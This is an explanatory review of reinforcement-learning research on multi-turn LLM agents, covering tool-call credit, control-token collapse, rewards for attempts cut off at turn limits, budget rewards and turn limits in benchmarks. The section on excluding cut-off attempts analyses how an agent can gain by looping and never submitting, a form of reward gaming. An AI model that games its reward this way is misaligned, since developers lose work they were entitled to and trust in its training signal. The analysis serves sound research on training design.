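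Training in the same experiments also damaged the agents in ways that the choice of decoding doesn't explain. At a learning rate of 0.00001, greedy success fell to 33.3%, and at twice that rate it fell to zero. Invalid output caused 63% of episodes to fail at the lower rate and 98% at the higher rate; the agents weren't gaming the reward by ending early. A penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the collapse at the higher rate but only kept the agent at its original score.

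### Negative credit for tool calls

Training can also weaken an agent by assigning credit to the wrong tokens. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to solve math problems using Python code. Its validation accuracy peaked at 38.95% after 200 training steps and fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% of a comparison model that used no tools.

The agent used Python in 67.8% of attempts during the first 200 steps and 72.1% during the next 300, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%. It continued to average a little over one call per correct attempt, while its average for incorrect attempts rose from 1.13 calls to 2.03.

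GRPO assigns the same advantage to every part of an attempt, so it reinforces all the tool calls in a correct attempt and penalizes all those in an incorrect one. The net effect on tool calls depends on whether the correct or incorrect attempts have more total weight.

The version of GRPO studied here counts each attempt's reward in the group average once per turn. The advantages therefore sum to zero across turns, with the positive total from correct attempts canceling the negative total from incorrect ones. The credit for tool-call tokens would also sum to zero if every turn contained the same number of them, but the sum is negative if turns in incorrect attempts contain more.

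Tool calls receive negative credit overall if and only if incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones. This holds for groups with both correct and incorrect attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, when the model being updated is the one that produced the attempts.

Suppose three of four attempts are correct. Each correct attempt makes one call and then answers, which takes two turns. The incorrect attempt makes three calls and then answers, which takes four turns. Every call is 60 tokens long.

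| | Three correct attempts | One incorrect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Total turns | 6 | 4 |
| Total tool-call tokens | 180 | 180 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn | 30 | 45 |
| Advantage of each token | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Tokens × advantage | +147 | −220 |

Because 6 of the 10 turns belong to correct attempts, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, which gives the two advantages. The total for tool calls is −73, even though most attempts succeeded. If the incorrect attempt had also averaged 30 tool-call tokens per turn, its total would have been −147, which would have canceled out the total from the correct attempts.

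If advantages are computed over whole attempts instead of turns, we compare tool-call tokens per attempt. The counts here are 60 and 180, so the total is negative again.

Retries make the imbalance worse. At step 500, the agent made another call in its next turn 89.4% of the time when its first call failed and 11.9% of the time when it succeeded. Incorrect attempts contain more retries, and each retry receives the same negative advantage, even if it fixes the error and the agent only later makes a mistake in its reasoning.

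The measurements fit this account, but they depend heavily on how attempts are weighted. Overall tool credit was negative in 80.8% of the 500 training batches when longer attempts had more weight in the update. Recalculating the credit for the same batches with equal weight for each attempt reduced that share to 8.2%.

Negative credit also can't fully explain the decline. The gap in tool-call tokens already had the harmful sign in 173 of the first 200 batches, when validation accuracy was still rising toward its peak. The gap later grew from an average of 24 tokens per turn to 122. The theory also doesn't predict on its own that calls will stay frequent while their quality falls, because a total over all tool-call tokens doesn't determine which calls become less likely.

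The study's proposed repair, called TACA, has three parts:

- It raises the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group by the same amount whenever their average is negative, so that the average becomes zero. In the example, the increase is about 0.20, which changes the two advantages to +1.02 and −1.02. Calls in correct attempts still do better than calls in incorrect ones.
- It compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts that answered directly, and adjusts the tokens that begin a tool call or an answer accordingly.
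- It stores tool calls from correct attempts and trains the model to reproduce them.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, TACA raised average accuracy from 28.6% with ordinary multi-turn GRPO to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Llama model also improved, by 3.4 and 1.6 points. On web shopping tasks, the smallest Qwen model's success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

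Removing any one of the three parts lowered the smallest Qwen model's average score by 2.7 to 3.0 points. Correcting the negative average and practicing directly on successful calls therefore both help, but the practice would be useful even if the credit theory were wrong. The study did not measure how much results vary between training seeds.

Models can earn similar rewards while using their tools very differently, as a comparison of the training methods ReTool and TACA shows. Over the first 100 steps, the smallest Qwen model answered 49.2% of training problems correctly with ReTool and 48.1% with TACA. But it used Python in only 1.5% of its attempts with ReTool, compared with 75.8% with TACA. The ReTool model later scored 28.6% on the six benchmarks, almost five points lower than the TACA model. The reward depended only on the answer, so it did not reflect that the ReTool model had nearly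 stopped using Python.

Developers can detect this problem by logging how many attempts use a tool, what share of calls run successfully, and how many tool-call tokens per turn correct and incorrect attempts contain. If tool use stays steady while execution success falls, as it did with the Python agent, that is a warning even if the reward looks good.

### Collapse through control tokens

An agent's tool calls can also break down more completely. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 300 multi-turn questions from the BFCL V3 benchmark. After GRPO training, the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.5% to zero. The score of the other model, which has 1.7 billion parameters and comes from a newer family, fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

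They trace the collapse to control tokens, the special markers that tell the harness where a tool call begins or where the model's turn ends. During training, some of these markers became far too probable and began to appear in the wrong places. Hao and colleagues sort the outputs into four states that developers can count in their logs:

1. A healthy tool call has matching markers and valid contents.
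2. A healthy response is ordinary text with no stray tool markers.
3. A polluted output mixes text with misplaced or incomplete markers.
4. A collapsed output consists of little more than markers, such as one that opens a call followed immediately by one that ends the turn.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, polluted outputs first became more common, and then collapsed outputs took over. At the same time, the reward dropped suddenly and the model drifted sharply from its starting copy. The reward curve shows this failure but not that formatting caused it. Counting polluted outputs could give an earlier warning.

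Hao and colleagues argue that the model can still use tools even though its call format is broken. They tested the smaller model on another benchmark, ACEBench. In the call format used for training, the trained model scored zero, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. In a different format, it scored 24.75%, compared with 26.0% for the untrained model. This is good evidence that the collapse did not erase what the model could do before, but not that training taught it anything, because it still scored slightly below the untrained model. It also scored zero on the multi-turn tasks in the second format, as it had before training.

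Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct tool calls prevented the collapse. The better of two versions also trained the model on written reviews of its attempts, and the smaller model trained this way reached 25.75% on BFCL V3. But on ACEBench, which uses an unfamiliar format, it scored only 12.0%, less than half its score before any training. The supervised training had stabilized the model's use of the familiar format and made it more dependent on that format.

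The two accounts describe different failures. In the mathematics study, the agent kept making calls the harness could recognize, but more of them failed when executed. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, well-formed calls disappeared. The credit account is based on a derivation showing when the overall signal turns negative, though the link between that and the decline is less certain. Observed outputs support the control-token account, but it doesn't derive why the markers become more probable.

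The two explanations are hard to reduce to one. Negative credit for a tool call also applies to the marker that opens the call, so on average it should make that marker less likely, but Hao and colleagues saw the marker spread. Both problems could still occur in the same run. The repairs don't help distinguish the two problems, because both repairs include practice on correct calls, which could help with either. A more informative experiment would record the credit and the probability of the opening marker throughout a single run, then correct only the negative credit and check whether the collapse still occurs.

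## What should training do with an attempt that runs out of turns?

When the harness cuts off an attempt, developers must decide how training should treat it. They have given such attempts zero reward, excluded them from the update, given half the reward for correct work, or subtracted more for each late turn. The choice affects whether an agent learns to stop in time, and research groups report opposite results from the same rule. Part of the difficulty comes from an older question in reinforcement learning about whether the limit is part of the task or only part of the training setup.

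### Ending and being cut off

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that what an agent should learn depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If a user allows only ten turns, the limit is part of the task, and anything the agent might have done on turn eleven doesn't count. But developers also stop attempts just to save computing or to move on to fresh tasks. If the finished agent will have more turns, the reward it would have earned after the cut-off still matters.

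Suppose an agent asked to move a meeting is still searching for it when it reaches a ten-turn limit, and would succeed 60% of the time if allowed to continue. If the limit exists only in training, the expected reward from that point is 0.6. Treating the attempt as finished sets this value to 0, so the update discourages a search that was going fairly well.

Some training methods can correct this because they learn a value function, an estimate v of the reward still to come from a given state. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, Pardo and colleagues set the learning target to

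r, if the task itself ended

r + γ × v(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Filling in the unseen remainder with an estimate is called bootstrapping. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot that had trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million.

When the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend counting no rewards after it and telling the agent how much time remains. In their simplest example, an agent in state A can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 on every further step there. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step. An agent that doesn't know the time can't do this because every moment in A looks the same. The best it can do is never jump.

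The hopping robot shows why the two cases need different treatment. When it knew its remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gains distance if the episode really ends there, but the robot would fall if it had to continue.

A language model agent can partly infer how much time has passed from the length of its conversation. If the limit is fixed, that may be enough, since Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time then carries the same information as remaining time. If the limit varies between users, the agent has to be told what it is.

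Bootstrapping is harder to apply to LLM agents. GRPO has no value function and compares the rewards of whole attempts. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all reinforcement learning methods for language models work from complete attempts, and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored. Without an estimate of the reward a cut-off attempt would have gone on to earn, developers must either choose a reward for it or leave it out of training.

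### Four rules applied to eight attempts

In the formulas below, r is 1 if the task is complete when the attempt stops and 0 if it isn't.

- Zero reward: R = r if the agent ended the attempt itself, and R = 0 if the harness did. DeepEyes, an agent that zooms into images to answer questions, learned under this rule, according to Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *AdaTurn*.
- Exclusion: the tokens of a cut-off attempt don't enter the update. Together AI excludes coding attempts that reach the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time limit. Dong, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *IMAgent*, do the same for an image agent that exceeds its turn or length limit or never answers. They say that such attempts destabilized training, and that exclusion avoids discouraging long exploration.
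- Half credit: R = r if the agent ended the attempt, and R = 0.5 × r if it ran out of turns, tokens or time. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, use this rule for a coding agent. When the agent reaches a limit, their harness submits whatever code it has written so far, so that the tests can run.
- Growing penalty: R = r + (L − n) / (T − L) once the number of turns n reaches a threshold L, where T is the turn limit. Golubev and colleagues use this rule.

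In the earlier example of eight attempts at moving a meeting, with a limit of ten turns, attempts 1 to 3 finish correctly and attempts 4 to 6 stop too early. The harness cuts off attempt 7, which has done the work but keeps checking the calendar, and attempt 8, which is still searching. If the growing penalty starts at turn 8 and attempts 1 to 6 end before then, attempt 7 earns 1 + (8 − 10) / (10 − 8) = 0 and attempt 8 earns −1.

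| Rule | Attempts 1–3 | Attempts 4–6 | Attempt 7 | Attempt 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.29 | −0.775 | −0.775 | −0.775 |
| Half credit | +1.21 | −0.94 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| Growing penalty from turn 8 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| Exclusion, zeros kept in the average | +1.29 | −0.775 | No update | No update |
| Exclusion, average over attempts 1–6 | +1.00 | −1.00 | No update | No update |

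Half credit is the only rule here that gives attempt 7 a positive advantage. It reinforces the calls that moved the meeting, but also the pointless checks that followed. The advantage is positive only when the group's average reward is below 0.5, so its sign depends on how hard the task is. If five of the other seven attempts had succeeded, attempt 7 would have had a negative advantage.

The growing penalty gives attempt 7 the same score as an attempt that stopped too early, and gives attempt 8 by far the lowest score. It also applies to agents that stop on their own. A correct finish on turn 9 earns 0.5, and one on turn 10 earns 0, the same as giving up on turn 3.

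The size of this penalty matters as much as its shape. Golubev and colleagues adapted it from *DAPO*, where a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and the penalty is at most 1. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping the same balance between reward and penalty when a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0 requires halving the penalty. Golubev and colleagues kept it at full size. With half the penalty, attempt 7 would earn 0.5, and its advantage would rise from −0.38 to +0.23.

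Excluding attempts 7 and 8 removes their direct influence on the update, but their zero rewards can still lower the group's average. If they do, the advantages of the other six attempts sum to about +1.55, so the update tends to make the agent's own actions more likely. If the average covers only those six, their advantages sum to zero. Song and colleagues describe Together AI's rule as a zero reward combined with masking, which suggests that the zeros stay in the average.

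### Why do developers disagree about exclusion?

Together AI trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without exclusion, and reports that exclusion prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In a run with exclusion, the agent also took more steps and wrote less in each. Together AI argues that rewarding an agent that stumbles on a fix and then alters unrelated files would reinforce the aimless changes too. It also argues that an agent has a reason to test its work before submitting if it can earn a reward only by submitting.

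This reasoning assumes that a cut-off attempt would otherwise earn the full reward whenever its code passes. In the meeting example, full credit would give attempt 7 an advantage of +1, the same as a clean finish. A zero reward would also prevent that, so the argument is a reason to avoid full credit, but it doesn't show that exclusion is the best alternative.

Song and colleagues tried excluding attempts that hit a limit when training their own coding agent, and its reward kept falling until training collapsed. Early in training, about 20% of attempts hit a limit. Testing showed that 24.3% of these attempts had left behind code that solved the problem, so about 5% of all attempts produced working code but received no reward. The agent often wrote and rewrote tests without submitting, either because it lacked confidence or because its own tests were stricter than the task required.

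With half credit and forced submission, the reward rose steadily, and the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified went from 57.8% before reinforcement learning to 61.4% after it. This shows that training with half credit can work, but the evidence against excluding cut-off attempts is a comparison of training curves. The two runs also differ in more than whether the update includes those attempts, because half credit raises the reward for some of them. Song and colleagues separately blame zero rewards for a collapse, but don't make clear whether it happened in another run.

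Golubev and colleagues object to exclusion for a different reason. In their training, very long attempts often came from an agent repeating itself. Discarding those attempts removes the examples that would teach the agent to stop looping, so looping can become more common. They also point out that the update assumes a fair sample of the agent's behavior, and filtering by length biases that sample. They offer this as an observation from their own work and give no side-by-side comparison.

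Simple arithmetic supports their concern. Suppose the group's average reward is a, and an agent close to its turn limit would be right with probability q if it submitted now. Ignoring division by the standard deviation, submitting gives an average advantage of q − a, while an excluded attempt contributes nothing. If a is 0.5 and q is 0.3, submitting has an average advantage of −0.2, so the agent does better by looping until it runs out of turns. Next-token probabilities must also add up to one, so an update that makes a wrong submission less likely makes the alternatives more likely, including another round of tests.

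Exclusion is the only one of the four rules under which an agent can gain by never submitting. With a zero reward, running out of turns gives an advantage of −a, which is never better than q − a. With half credit, the same unfinished work earns half as much if the agent doesn't submit it. With a growing penalty, the agent loses more reward the longer it waits.

This could explain the collapse of an agent that already hesitated to submit, but the evidence is indirect. Song and colleagues report that attempts grew longer under half credit, while reward was also growing. In tests with a limit of 150 turns, attempts by the agent trained with half credit clustered at 120 to 140 turns, whereas before reinforcement learning the agent had tended to submit earlier. So half credit may also encourage agents to use most of their turns. After every turn, the harness showed the agent how many steps remained,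 which may help explain why it so often stopped just short of the limit.

Song and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the starting models and the training data. Together AI applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-32B, using about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, which Song and colleagues consider relatively simple. Song's team used a more varied set of tasks and first fine-tuned their model on long demonstrations from two stronger models.

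Together AI's failed experiments give this explanation some support. It tried reinforcement learning on four models that it had fine-tuned on attempts by Anthropic's Claude models, and none improved after 100 iterations. Training on two other collections of tasks also brought limited gains. But Together AI doesn't describe these runs as collapsing, and it doesn't report comparison runs without exclusion.

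The image agent Mini-o3 was also trained on demonstrations first, and its training also excluded cut-off attempts, yet it performed well when it had enough turns. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is therefore not enough to make exclusion fail, although searching an image is quite different from repairing software. The two coding projects also differed in other ways, such as the number of attempts sampled per task, which was eight at Together AI and four in Song and colleagues' work.

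The results are compatible if the effect of excluding cut-off attempts depends on what those attempts contain. Exclusion can help when many of them succeeded by accident and would otherwise get full credit. But if the agent has finished the work and doesn't submit it, exclusion discards useful examples and leaves the failure to submit unpenalized. Developers can tell which case applies by grading the work left by cut-off attempts, as Song and colleagues did, and by tracking the share of attempts that hit a limit. If that share keeps rising under exclusion, exclusion is probably one cause of the increase.

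Excluding an attempt is easier to defend when the agent had no part in the failure. Song and colleagues exclude attempts whose software container failed to start, but oppose excluding those that ran out of turns. Running out of turns, unlike a container failure, is usually a result of the agent's choices.

### Eleven rewards under a stated budget

Lamb and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in October 2026. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. Each AppWorld agent had a budget of steps, app calls or generated tokens, and each BabyAI agent had a budget of turns. The four budget types and two model sizes made eight settings, with a separate agent trained for each combination of setting and reward.

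Each training attempt received one of six budgets at random. For the larger model on AppWorld, step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. The harness showed the total budget at the start and the remaining budget after every turn. Each GRPO group contained eight attempts at the same task with the same budget, and advantages were not divided by the standard deviation.

In most of these runs, an attempt could continue past its budget up to a higher cap, which was 40 or 50 turns on AppWorld. The reward could therefore depend on how far the agent overspent. One of the eleven rewards ignored the budget and paid for task success alone. The table shows the other ten, using these symbols:

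- c is the amount spent divided by the budget, and o is the overrun, which is c − 1 when the agent is over budget and 0 otherwise.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero.
- Λ is a price for overspending, learned separately for each budget. It rises while more than 5% of attempts at that budget overspend.

The third column gives the reward when an agent with a budget of 10 turns needs 15 to succeed. "Best" is the share of tested budgets at which a reward produced the highest rate of success within budget. "Gap" is how many percentage points that rate fell below the best reward's, averaged over the tested budgets.

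| Name | Reward | Success in 15 turns, budget of 10 | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | r − 0.5 × min(o, 1), minus Λ if over budget | 0.25 to 0.75 | 10.8% | 2.92 |
| Gate | r within budget, 0 over it | 0 | 12.4% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | r − min(1, c/2) | 0.25 | 11.6% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | r + 1 − 2σ(2o) | 0.54 | 20.1% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | r − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.27 | 14.0% | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | r × e^(−2o) | 0.37 | 7.8% | 4.32 |
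| Gate-Neg | r within budget, −1 over it | −1 | 16.1% | 6.00 |
| Rate | r, minus Λ if over budget | 0 to 1 | 3.1% | 7.46 |
| Trunc | r, with the attempt stopped at the budget | 0 | 6.6% | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | r − 0.5 × min(o, 1) | 0.75 | 3.1% | 14.01 |

Models that were told their budget still often failed to complete tasks within it. With a budget of 36 steps on AppWorld, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model succeeded within budget in only 37% of attempts, and the 4-billion-parameter model in 19%. Training on task success alone raised these rates, but the agents still often exceeded the budget. The better budget rewards improved both success within budget and compliance, the share of attempts that end within budget when the harness doesn't enforce it.

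The agents achieved this partly by doing more in each step. With a budget of 10 steps, the larger models trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with about 1 after training on task success alone. Every agent's prompt included advice to combine calls, so training with these rewards seems to have made the agents follow advice they would otherwise have ignored.

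No reward came first on every measure. Dual had the smallest average gap, Sigmoid-Gate was most often the best at a given budget, and Gate-Neg generally produced the highest compliance. Success and compliance conflict near the limit. Suppose an agent that continues has a 30% chance of finishing within budget and will otherwise exceed it. If it stops now, it fails within budget and earns 0 under both Gate and Gate-Neg. Continuing earns an average of 0.3 under Gate, but 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 under Gate-Neg. Under Gate-Neg, the agent therefore does better to stop unless its chance of finishing within budget is above 50%.

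Gate and Trunc both reward only success within the turn budget. Trunc stops the attempt when the budget runs out, while Gate lets it continue and includes the extra turns in the update. Gate's gap was less than half the size of Trunc's. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the agent learns from late actions that lead to a reward of 0 while other attempts in the group succeed. Trunc uses less compute because the harness doesn't run the extra turns.

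They also offer a reason why Dual does better than Rate. If all eight attempts in a group fail and go over budget, Rate subtracts the same penalty from each, so every advantage is zero. Dual's penalty also depends on the size of the overrun. On a budget of 10 turns, an attempt that takes 12 loses 0.1 and one that takes 18 loses 0.4, so the agent can learn to reduce its overruns before it has ever succeeded. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because Gate also gives every attempt in such a group the same reward, and its gap was only 0.41 points larger than Dual's.

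Linear-Mag did worst, but that isn't strong evidence against Golubev and colleagues' penalty. Linear-Mag starts when the agent reaches its budget, and it still gives a success a reward of at least 0.5, however far the agent goes over. Their penalty is twice as large relative to the reward for success, and it starts before the limit and reaches its full size at the limit, so an agent has much more to gain from finishing early.

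The small differences near the top of the table shouldn't guide the choice of reward, because most results come from a single training run per reward and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated Linear-Mag in one setting, three runs differed by around ten percentage points at intermediate budgets, while three Sigmoid-Gate runs differed by a few points. Sigmoid-Gate still generally beat Linear-Mag at tight and intermediate budgets, but the four best average gaps lie within one point of each other.

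The comparison also does not settle the dispute over exclusion. None of the eleven objectives excludes attempts for overspending or gives half credit for correct work at a cut-off. The training program also discarded some parts of attempts with negative advantages to keep them to at most a quarter of each batch. This reduced what the model could learn from overspending under every reward, and may have affected some rewards more than others.

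### Making the last turn an answer

Liang and colleagues avoid having to score an attempt that has no answer. Their agent, AdaTurn, answers questions about detailed images by zooming in on parts of them. The prompt states the maximum number of turns, which varies from 4 to 12 during training. If the agent asks for another zoom on its last turn, the harness removes that request, adds a message that the tool budget is exhausted and has the model answer from what it has already seen. The program then scores the answer and trains on the whole attempt.

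Song and colleagues' forced submission also produces something to grade, but the harness submits the code and the model makes no final decision. In AdaTurn, the model writes the answer itself, so training can improve how well it uses incomplete evidence. Liang and colleagues argue that a zero reward would discourage long searches, while excluding the attempt would give the agent no practice at the point where it needs to answer.

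AdaTurn is compared with Mini-o3, which uses a model of the same size and whose training excluded cut-off attempts. VisualProbe tests whether a model can find small details in images, and MME-RealWorld covers a wider range of real scenes.

| Test | Mini-o3, 4 turns | AdaTurn, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns | AdaTurn, 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProbe, hard | 26.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% | 48.1% |
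| VisualProbe, medium | 36.7% | 47.6% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| MME-RealWorld | 50.1% | 64.0% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

AdaTurn scores much higher at 4 turns and loses almost nothing at 32. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the gap at 4 turns on the hard VisualProbe questions was even larger, with AdaTurn scoring 45.9% against 24.9%.

Liang and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the forced answer. They tested three variants: leaving the earlier turns out of the update, training on the forced answer alone, and adding a reward for format. All three did worse than the full method but still beat Mini-o3 at 4 turns. Because every variant kept the forced answer, these tests don't separate its effect from the effects of stating the turn limit or training with varied limits. Having the harness make Mini-o3 answer on its last turn, with no further training, might also close part of the gap.

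A forced answer suits tasks whose only output is an answer. In the meeting example, a closing message on turn ten would make attempt 7 a success, because the agent had already done the work. In attempt 8, the agent could tell the user that it hadn't found the meeting, but the meeting would still be on the wrong day. For tasks like this, the agent needs to know its turn limit early enough to act on it.

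## How does the turn limit in a test change the result?

An agent that fails a task within ten turns might finish it within thirty, so its score depends on the turn limit. Longer limits tend to raise scores, but some agents gain much more than others, so raising the limit can change which agent scores higher. Benchmarks also differ in how they score an attempt that the limit cuts off, which can change a score by several points even when the agents do the same things.

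### Counting attempts and turns together

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure called Pass@(K,T). It is the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of K fresh attempts at a task when each attempt is limited to T turns.

More attempts from scratch don't always make up for a low turn limit. Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of a film's director. It must search for the film to learn the director's name, then search for the director. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent has to guess the nationality every time.

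A simple example shows how the turn limit can reverse a ranking. Two coding agents submit a program each turn and see which tests it fails. The untrained agent's first program is right 40% of the time, and each later revision repairs a faulty program 5% of the time. The trained agent's first program is right only 30% of the time, but each revision succeeds 15% of the time. For a single attempt, the chance of success is

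Pass@(1,T) = 1 − (1 − first) × (1 − repair)^(T − 1)

| Turn limit | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 45.9% | 49.4% |
| 10 | 62.2% | 83.8% |

The untrained agent scores higher with a limit of two turns but more than 20 points lower with a limit of ten. It also gains more from starting over than from a long attempt. If attempts are independent, at least one of two one-turn attempts succeeds 64% of the time, slightly more often than a single ten-turn attempt.

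The number of attempts can reverse a ranking too. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to answer questions using a search tool, and tested it on 100 questions that require two dependent searches. With up to five rounds of searching, the untrained model scored 36.3% in a single attempt and the trained one 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model led by 81% to 77%. That lead comes from five questions that only the trained model solved and one that only the untrained model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Neither model gained much from rounds after the second, so training didn't teach the model to use longer search chains.

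Zhai and colleagues ran new attempts for every turn limit. *OfficeTown* (2026) avoids this by reusing finished runs. An attempt at one of its 406 tasks counts towards the score at limit T only if it ended within T turns. An agent that moves a meeting by turn six but keeps checking the calendar until turn ten therefore scores zero at a limit of eight, even though it had already done the work.

Reusing runs also can't show how an agent adapts when the prompt states a tighter limit. Because the agent may act differently under different limits, Pass@(K,T) can fall as T rises. Zhai and colleagues argue that it can't, because an attempt that succeeds in five turns would still succeed with ten available, but this assumes the agent acts the same way under both limits.

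### When training helps only with enough turns

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a much larger comparison. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in four environments and tested them at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum number of turns. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program and revises it after seeing the test results. In FrozenLake, the agent has to reach a goal in a grid world. BFCL V3 tests tool calls, and in InterCode-SQL the agent queries a database.

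The table gives Pass@(8,T) scores for the 8-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO training at the maximum limit. Pass@(8,T) is the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Environment | Maximum turns | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-MT | 10 | 42.8 → 31.5 | 51.6 → 54.5 | 54.6 → 60.8 | 56.8 → 66.5 |
| FrozenLake | 70 | 34.0 → 31.9 | 49.5 → 58.8 | 52.7 → 68.5 | 58.5 → 78.0 |
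| BFCL V3 | 24 | 4.8 → 3.8 | 23.2 → 27.5 | 29.4 → 39.0 | 37.8 → 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL | 10 | 29.8 → 27.0 | 34.9 → 40.5 | 37.6 → 45.7 | 40.8 → 49.4 |

On DeepCoder-MT, training raised the model's score by almost 10 points when the test allowed ten turns, but lowered it by 11 points when the test allowed two or three. A developer who tested only at ten turns would miss that loss. In all four environments, training lowered the model's score at the tightest limit and raised it at every other limit. The smaller model showed the same pattern, except that its score on InterCode-SQL at the tightest limit was 23.1% both before and after training.

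In environments other than DeepCoder-MT, the losses at the tightest turn limit are at most 2.8 points, and the scores have no error margins. These results are better evidence that the benefit of training disappears under a tight limit than that training does harm.

Tight limits can also make tasks impossible. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues calculated the highest score that any agent could reach at each limit, using the shortest path on each map for FrozenLake and the reference tool calls for BFCL V3. In both environments, the highest possible score fell as the limit tightened but remained well above what either model scored. In the other two environments, it stays at 100% because the agent can in principle submit a correct answer on its first turn.

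Impossible tasks would narrow the gap between two agents but not reverse their ranking. The check is weakest for BFCL V3, because the reference calls assume an agent that makes no unnecessary calls. A good agent may need extra turns to look things up, so the highest realistic score could be lower. Both models score below 5% on BFCL V3 at the tightest limit, so their ranking there means little.

The result could also come from scoring the best of eight attempts. Training often makes a model's attempts more alike, so the extra seven add less. A trained agent could therefore score higher on a single attempt but lower on the best of eight. Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit only in tests with eight attempts, but they also compared the models one step at a time.

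### Better recovery without better steps

For this comparison, Zhu and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter model in FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT. They collected intermediate states, half from the untrained model's attempts and half from the trained model's. Both models then chose a next action 16 times from each state. In FrozenLake, the program could calculate the exact value of every move, assuming the best possible play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the value of a submitted program was the share of tests it passed.

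Training raised the number of completed tasks, but the trained model's average action was better in only 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states and 42.8% of FrozenLake states.

The result reversed when Zhu and colleagues introduced an error and had both models continue from the same damaged state. In FrozenLake, the error was a random move that took the agent farther from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program so that it passed fewer tests.

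| Measure, from the same state | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model chose better, ordinary states | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| States where the trained model chose better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Untrained model goes on to succeed after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model goes on to succeed after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training mainly improves recovery from errors and persistence over long attempts. They found that the trained model's early steps in an attempt were no better than the untrained model's, and sometimes worse, but its later steps were better. This would explain the results at different turn limits, since a tight limit ends an attempt before the agent has had time to repair its mistakes.

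The step comparison is better evidence for this than the success rates. The trained model also succeeds more often from an ordinary start when it has enough turns, so its higher success rate after an error doesn't by itself show that it is especially good at recovering. The injected errors may also differ from an agent's own mistakes, which may be harder for it to notice. A test on BFCL V3 partly addresses this concern by starting from 191 tool-call errors in the two models' own attempts. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

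Step quality and attempt-level reward diverged gradually during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the attempt-level reward rose by 0.331, while step quality fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured step quality on a fixed set of 512 states, all from the untrained model's attempts. The trained model may seldom reach such states, which could exaggerate the decline. But in the comparison above, half the states came from the trained model's attempts, and there was still no general improvement.

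A lower step score also doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost ability. With ten turns and a reward only for eventual success, a coding agent gets the same reward for a correct program on turn five as on turn one. It can therefore submit a rough draft first to learn which tests fail, without losing reward. With only two or three turns, this habit lowers its score a lot. The prompt stated the turn limit in every test, but during ordinary training the limit had always been the maximum, so the agent had no reason to learn to adjust to it.

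Zhu and colleagues also find evidence in the probabilities that the models assign to text. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own. But over the trained model's whole successful attempts, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities reached about 228 in the trained model's favor, compared with 26 for the untrained model's successful attempts. They take this as a sign that training helps the model combine ordinary steps into long, successful attempts.

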